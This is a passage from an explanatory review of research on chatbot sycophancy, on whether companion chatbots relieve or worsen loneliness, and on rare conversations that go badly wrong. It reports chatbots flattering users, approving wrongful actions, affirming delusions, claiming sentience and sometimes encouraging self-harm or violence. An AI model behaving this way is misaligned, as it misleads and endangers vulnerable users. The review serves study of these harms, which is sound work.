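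Small Llama models trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained to favour the opposite values. The gap is small given that the researchers had looked for values that would produce one. Some values chosen at random raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, and others lowered it.

### Approval of a user's conduct

A chatbot can flatter users without agreeing with a false statement. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it rejects the user's claim but approves of their action. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive approval of a user's actions, perspective or self-image.

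A study of 11 models found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When they took a clear position on potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time. But a model typically took a clear position in only about 1,400 of its 6,560 replies about such actions, so endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies.

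Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
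|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

*Differences in points on a seven-point scale between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.*

People who received approval also rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. A warm tone made no clear difference to these judgments. People trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but it didn't influence their view of the conflict any more than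 a reply labelled as AI did.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more certain and how much came from criticism making them less certain. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation. The "dependence" in the title means that people said they were willing to return, and the study did not track whether they did.

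### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

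The model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in going with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model.

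This is the clearest public example of a company mistaking users' approval for benefit to them, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal. User feedback also helped the company discover the problem, so people's reactions over several days may contain information that a rating of one reply does not.

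### Sycophancy in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real conversations from March and April. An autograder found about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It classified Claude's behaviour as sycophantic in 9 per cent of them. The rate was 25 per cent in conversations about relationships and 38 per cent in those about spirituality. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

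Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user objected to its replies and 9 per cent of those where the user did not. Anthropic used such objections to write practice conversations for its next models, and another copy of Claude graded the replies. In relationship-advice conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that other changes to the model may explain some of the improvement.

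Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from different companies, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages written to draw undue agreement. Rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, so it is avoidable. Adding a paragraph about the user raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The average rate was 34 per cent when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14 per cent when the user seemed open to it. Models may therefore be least likely to challenge the people who most need a second opinion.

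Sycophancy can also increase without training on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

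The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Three models trained in the same way on cold, direct replies were about as accurate as before or better, so the training process itself was not the cause. Apart from one small model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

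Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the conflict between kindness and honesty from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. They don't claim that every way of making a chatbot warmer has this effect. Training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, might avoid it, but they didn't test this.

### The case for giving people what they like

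A supportive reply can be the right one. Someone who has just made a painful decision may want encouragement rather than another review of the arguments. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 students, many of whom said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that behaved like a friend than one that behaved like a coach. When OpenAI released GPT-5, many users publicly asked the company to bring back GPT-4o.

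In the comparison of advice on self-discipline, raters generally scored GPT-4o above GPT-5, although they also considered GPT-4o slightly more sycophantic. They may have had good reasons for this preference, since a somewhat sycophantic model may still give the more useful advice.

Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in Claude conversations, don't regard choosing to defer to someone else's judgment as a problem in itself. But they think people have to discover their own values, so a chatbot that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower that user, even if the intent is good. This applies to chatbots that lecture people as well as those that flatter them.

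An evaluator who overrides people's preferences therefore needs another standard of what is good for them. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to apologise as desirable, which it often is, but an apology may also keep someone in a relationship with a person who mistreats them. Anthropic grades its practice conversations against its own written principles for Claude, and says that what counts as good guidance remains an open question. OpenAI accepts in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

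These are good reasons to be open about the standard, but approval is still an unreliable one. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". It is reasonable to knowingly choose comfort, but people who want an honest opinion and get comfort instead have not made that choice, even if they rate the answer highly.

### Ratings, regret and results

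Immediate ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, and they record things only the user knows, such as whether a reply was hurtful or missed the point. But people give them before they have acted on the advice, and Claude users approved more of conversations that could disempower them. In the British advice trial, most people said they had followed GPT-4o's suggestions but felt no lasting benefit, so even acting on advice is poor evidence that it helped.

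Asking whether users later regret following an answer takes some of its consequences into account and still leaves the judgment to them. Some Claude users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later told it, "it wasn't me", or said that they should have trusted their own intuition. A thumbs-up rating would not capture this harm. But chat logs include only the regrets that users came back to talk about, and people also regret sensible decisions that turned out badly.

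Measured outcomes, such as whether two friends were still speaking six months later, depend less on the user's opinion of the chatbot than ratings of its answers do. Researchers still have to choose which outcomes count, and a lasting friendship is not always a good outcome. They would also need a comparison group, since many friends make up without any advice.

An experiment could test how well people's immediate ratings of a chatbot's advice predict what they think of it later and how things turn out. Researchers would recruit people who were in a conflict with someone and randomly assign them to a chatbot that took their side, one that challenged them, or one that offered sympathy and asked about the other person's point of view. Participants would rate the conversation right after it ended. Months later, they would reread it alongside the replies the other versions would have given and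 say which they wished they had received. The researchers would also ask the other person in the conflict how things had gone.

If the version with the best immediate ratings also did best months later, companies could train on approval with more confidence. If it did worse, they would have to give ratings less weight in personal conversations, even if users then liked the chatbot less. Some participants should also choose their own version after reading an honest description of all three. If they chose the chatbot that took their side and never regretted it, it would be hard to argue that they had been misled, although the other person in the conflict might still be worse off.

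## Whether regular chatbot use harms well-being and social life

Someone with nobody to talk to can get a patient, friendly reply from a chatbot at any hour. Advocates of companion chatbots, which developers design to act as friends or partners, therefore expect them to relieve loneliness. Critics expect chatbots to displace human contact, because people can spend an evening chatting with an AI instead of seeing friends, or ask it for a recipe instead of phoning an aunt. Both could be right, since a chatbot might comfort people in the short term but leave them with fewer friends after a year.

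In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a sample of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Four per cent did so daily.

### Why surveys of lonely users prove little

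Users of companion chatbots could be lonelier than other people even if the chatbots had no effect, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them use a companion chatbot, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 users, 100 (56 per cent) are lonely, compared with 12 per cent of non-users. Even if the chatbot ended loneliness for a fifth of its lonely users, 44 per cent of users would still be lonely, so a survey comparing users with non-users could make a helpful product look harmful.

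Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service on which people create and talk to artificial characters. Just under 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 244 participants who donated chats, more than 80 per cent of those chats involved seeking emotional or social support. Researchers who rely on stated motives will miss much of this use for companionship and support.

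Well-being was lower among intensive users who had few friends and relatives, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. It was also lower among people who confided more sensitive information, although confiding in other people usually goes with better well-being. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, said that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A single survey can't show that, because people in distress have more sensitive things to confide, so distress may explain both the confiding and the low well-being.

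The same laboratory also surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Those who were still heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the displacement account, but the researchers measured face-to-face contact only in the second survey, when they also measured later well-being, so they can't tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or whether people with less company had kept using chatbots. Engagement in the first survey had no direct link to well-being a year later, and the indirect links were only 0.02 to 0.03 SD.

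In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected. The evidence of harm therefore depends on the measure used, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

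Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first. But a break-up might make someone turn to a chatbot straight away and feel isolated months later, which would make the chatbot look like the cause of the isolation.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Random assignment removes these doubts only for the factors that researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

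Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in. Although the experiment was randomised, it did not assign people to spend more time with ChatGPT, so lonelier participants may have talked to it more.

The lack of difference between the groups also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, since every participant used it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that Fang and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether either change would have happened anyway, because they had no group that didn't use ChatGPT. The correlations with time spent were also small, with standardised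 coefficients of at most 0.06.

### Companions compared with other activities

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a paper led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, provides some of the best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness. In a short experiment, talking with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than other activities. In a week-long experiment, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness daily on a 100-point scale. The researchers write in *Can AI make us less lonely?*, published in To Vima, that loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among people who talked with a companion chatbot every day.

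The companion may not have caused most of that fall. According to UX Tigers, loneliness also fell by 10 points in the control group, perhaps because people felt that the researchers questioning them every day cared about them. That leaves 6 or 7 points for the chatbot. The researchers report a larger difference, with day-to-day loneliness 14 points lower among people with a companion than among those without one, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

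The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

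A chatbot may do as well as a stranger over fifteen minutes but not over two weeks, because a fellow student can become a friend and introduce other friends. But the comparison was not perfectly even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the paired students had briefly met in person and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

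Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

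With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD, but would miss an effect of 0.3 SD more than half the time. The trial is therefore evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but it can't rule out an effect of the size usually found in this field.

Guingrich and Graziano also tried to explain why Replika might affect some people more than others. People who wanted more company at the start attributed more human qualities to it, such as feelings and consciousness. Those who saw it as more human also said it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better, but they showed no greater change on the broader questionnaire about social health. Some players attributed human qualities to the word games and also reported a greater effect on their relationships, so part of the pattern may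 reflect how people answer questionnaires.

Four weeks after the trial, 22 per cent of Replika users who answered a follow-up said they had kept using it, compared with 62 per cent of word-game players. Replika was evidently not very habit-forming for randomly chosen adults, though people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

### Chatbots that try to form a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, mostly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people attached to it. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of the 2,028 adults from their survey then talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or British politics, and to use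 a model that either did or didn't remember previous conversations.

At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who had used the warmer versions still reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a 6-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. A company that relied on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much people continue to like a warm chatbot.

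The researchers also sorted people by how their ratings changed, and found that 23 per cent liked the AI less over time while becoming sadder to leave it. That share means little by itself, because about 25 per cent would have landed in this group if both ratings had drifted up or down at random. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. When people had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person in every 23 showed this pattern. With a warm version and emotional subjects together, it was about one extra person in every 11.

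None of this changed well-being by much. Warmth changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which included loneliness, by 0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 SD). The emotional-conversation group did no worse than a separate group who had talked with the AI only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm, though this comparison was not randomised.

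Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version of Llama, not the warmest one. The researchers tested 100 commercial and open models and estimated that a typical 2025 model was already about halfway between Llama's normal warmth and that of the moderately warm version.

### A well-being app tested by its makers

A chatbot can also be designed to encourage people to spend time with each other. In the app Flourish, an AI character called Sunnie asks students how they feel and suggests exercises, such as complimenting somebody or keeping a journal. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges in autumn 2024 to either receive the app or join a waiting list. The researchers asked the students with the app to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

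By the end, positive mood was 0.33 SD higher in the app group. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but a little faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging also grew more. Negative mood, depression, anxiety and stress did not clearly change.

Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. Another author, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. Researchers with no stake in the company recruited the students and collected the data, which offers some protection against bias. A bigger weakness is that the control group was a waiting list, so novelty and attention could explain the gains. The team also measured more than a dozen outcomes. For the main ones that improved, differences in trend this large would occur by chance alone two to five times in a hundred. Another team should repeat the trial with a control app that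 offers the same exercises without a chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

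Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported meeting more people in person and having more social support. Their mood, wider well-being and time spent working did not clearly change. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42 per cent described an improvement and about as many described little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot.

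This is the best evidence so far that practical use displaces human contact, because the researchers randomly assigned people to abstain. But the effect is small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published result, of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time, which is below the customary 5 per cent threshold, but not far below.

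The two groups also had different financial incentives to stay in the study. People could earn an $80 bonus for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day, and 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for drop-out, but they could adjust only for factors they had measured. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

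Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group also said they were using AI less than the others. However, usage records from 326 people showed no clear difference between the groups in how much ChatGPT use had changed. Either the records covered too few people to detect the difference, or participants reported their AI use inaccurately, in which case they may have reported their loneliness inaccurately too. A lasting benefit would still make sense if people had revived friendships during the break.

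The displacement explanation also suggests that people who had spent the most time with AI each day should gain most from stopping, but they did not. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer. These users may have built AI into more of their routines, but they may also differ from newer users in other ways, since the researchers did not assign when people started.

### How the results fit together

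| Trial | Tested | Compared with | Length | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Companion chatbot | No companion | 1 week | Lower |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot | Daily journal | 2 weeks | No better |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot | Cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No clear difference |
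| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish app | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Slightly lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Slightly lower without AI |

*The result for Kirk and colleagues is for a combined score of loneliness and social connectedness.*

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the control groups. In trials lasting a week or more, chatbots reduced loneliness when the control group received nothing comparable, but not when it kept a journal or played word games. This suggests that attention and a daily routine account for part of the benefit. Similarly, in the British advice trial, talking about a personal problem did no more lasting good than talking about a hobby.

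Short experiments show that a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for an evening, but this may not change how lonely they are a month later. The evidence on a year of use comes only from surveys, which can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of the user's circumstances.

Another difference between the products is that ChatGPT can replace the small requests people make of each other, while Flourish encourages users to approach others. Loneliness fell when people stopped using ChatGPT and when they started using Flourish, and in Canada it fell when students texted each other. More contact with people could explain all three results, but none of the trials isolated its effect.

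It is less clear which users are at risk. The surveys suggest that people with few friends fare worst, but they were also the most likely to have been lonely already. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference in reported social effects between more and less vulnerable Replika users, but the groups had only 31 and 47 people. Rare crises would also barely show up in average results.

### Teenagers

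A nationally representative survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that about three quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month. Far fewer seem to depend on one for help. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12 per cent had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

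These figures measure how common the practice is, not its effects. The trials described above recruited adults or university students, and their results may not apply to a 14-year-old. A teenager who is still learning how to make friends could lose more than an adult would by practising on a companion that never takes offence. A teenager with nobody to confide in could also gain more.

To test whether companion chatbots harm teenagers, researchers could ask a random half of existing teenage users to take a break, with consent from the teenagers and their parents, and offer help to anyone who found this distressing. Assigning teenagers to use a companion for months to see whether it harms them would be hard to justify.

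### A trial that could separate relief from displacement

The most useful trial would recruit lonely adults who want a companion chatbot but have not yet used one. Researchers would randomly assign them to a companion chatbot, regular conversations with another person, or an equally engaging activity without conversation, such as word games, and follow them for a year. They would measure loneliness and contact with other people, using phone records or friends' reports to track contact where participants agreed. If the chatbot group became less lonely than the word-game group and saw friends as often, the view that companion chatbots relieve loneliness would be right for these users. If the chatbot group saw less of other people and ended up lonelier, the better explanation would be that chatbots displace human contact.

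A second trial would cover people who already use AI, including those who use it mainly for work. Half would give up AI for several months, and the other half would give up something else, such as a favourite game, for the same pay. Both groups would then be making a sacrifice and have the same financial reason to stay in the trial.

Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups, or about 1,960 if a fifth dropped out, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between them. An effect this small would matter little to most individuals, but it could matter for a society where hundreds of millions of people use the same products.

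## How often conversations go badly wrong

In some widely reported cases, people have become delusional, harmed themselves or died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The trials of well-being can't show how common this is, mainly because they are too small. Suppose a crisis happens to one person in 10,000 without a chatbot and to two in 10,000 with one. If researchers gave the chatbot to 1,000 people, there would be only an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them would have a crisis. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. Researchers also tend to exclude the people at greatest risk. The British advice trial, for example, excluded people in crisis.

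Researchers rely on usage logs, simulated users, and clinical or legal cases. Only the cases regularly record what happened to the user afterwards, and they cover only people who came to the attention of a doctor or lawyer.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated each for three kinds of disempowerment potential:

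- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot. In a severe case, the user might trust nobody else's ethical guidance.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In a severe case, this happens across many areas of life.

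A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote summaries, which let the researchers study common patterns without reading users' messages.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

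The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or society. For software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, the share was below 1 per cent. The overall rate is low partly because so much of Claude's use is for programming. A chatbot that people used mainly for company could have a much higher rate even if it gave the same replies.

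False beliefs often began with the user proposing an idea and the chatbot agreeing emphatically, and seldom with something the chatbot made up. In some conversations, the chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was spying on the user, who then described an even larger conspiracy.

### Potential and actual harm

A conversation with the potential to cause harm may not cause any. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to the doctor. Doctors control access to medicines and shape what patients believe about their own health, so they have the potential to disempower patients, but a good doctor uses the same position to help them.

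The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it or otherwise shown that they accepted it. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message written by the chatbot that they later regretted. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment.

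Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people may not recognise a false belief or mention a regret. But classification errors could also make the rates too high. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, so confusing "moderate" with "severe" still counted as agreement. Even a very low error rate matters when real cases are rare. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The initial screening lowers the rates, since it missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations in testing.

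The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so the growth of those topics can't fully explain the increase.

The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would leave troubling conversations as a larger share of the sample. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

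Approval was above average for conversations with disempowerment potential, including those in which users had adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. A company may therefore learn from its ratings about messages users regret sending, but not about delusions they still believe.

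### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of a crisis or of heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
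| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

*The figure for messages about suicide uses a broader definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.*

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) was still citing this publication in August 2026, and noted that nobody had independently verified its figures. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. To find most of the real cases, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms from its classifier. Some users also appear in more than one row of the table.

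A weekly rate also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.07 per cent, if the same people showed signs of psychosis every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if they were different people each week.

Surveys can give much higher numbers because they measure something else. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 per cent of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The survey recorded what teenagers remembered a chatbot saying, whereas OpenAI looked for signs of distress in a week of conversations.

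OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards, depending on the type of problem. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These results concern the quality of the replies, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer users came to harm.

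### Why the background rate matters

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a week, and 0.07 per cent of them, or 70,000, show signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them might have been ill anyway. To estimate how many, researchers need the background rate, the share of similar people who would show the same signs without using a chatbot. The background rates in this table are invented.

| Background rate | People expected to show signs without the chatbot | Difference among users |
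|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 20,000 | 50,000 more |
| 0.06% | 60,000 | 10,000 more |
| 0.07% | 70,000 | None |
| 0.09% | 90,000 | 20,000 fewer |

The same 70,000 people could be evidence of serious harm, no overall effect or even a benefit. Even if there were no overall effect, the chatbot might have made some people ill while helping an equal number of others.

Researchers also have to compare chatbot users with similar people. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, compared with 13 per cent of everyone aged 12 to 21. Psychosis most often begins between 18 and 21. If researchers compared these users with adults of all ages, they might blame chatbots for illnesses that are more common at that age. Even among people of the same age, those who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more often.

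Researchers would also have to measure both rates in the same way. The rate of hospital diagnoses is a poor comparison for the rate of possible signs of psychosis in chats, because many people with psychosis never mention it to a chatbot, and some people who sound delusional are writing fiction.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied conversations that had already gone badly wrong. They obtained 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. About four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

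The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used an autograder to search the chat logs for them. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and over a third attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in all but one of the logs.

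Users and chatbots often reinforced each other's behaviour. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

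Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17 per cent of these cases. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17 and 33 per cent, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence.

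Two of the researchers checked every message that the autograder had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. In ordinary conversations, where real cases are much rarer, a larger share of the messages flagged by an equally error-prone autograder would be false alarms. This is another reason to be cautious about precise figures from automated searches of millions of chats.

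Jared Moore, who led the study, said in Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The study's chat logs clearly show chatbots endorsing delusions but, like other case reports, don't show that chatbots caused them. Nor can the logs show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs with no sign of delusions.

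### Medical records and individual cases

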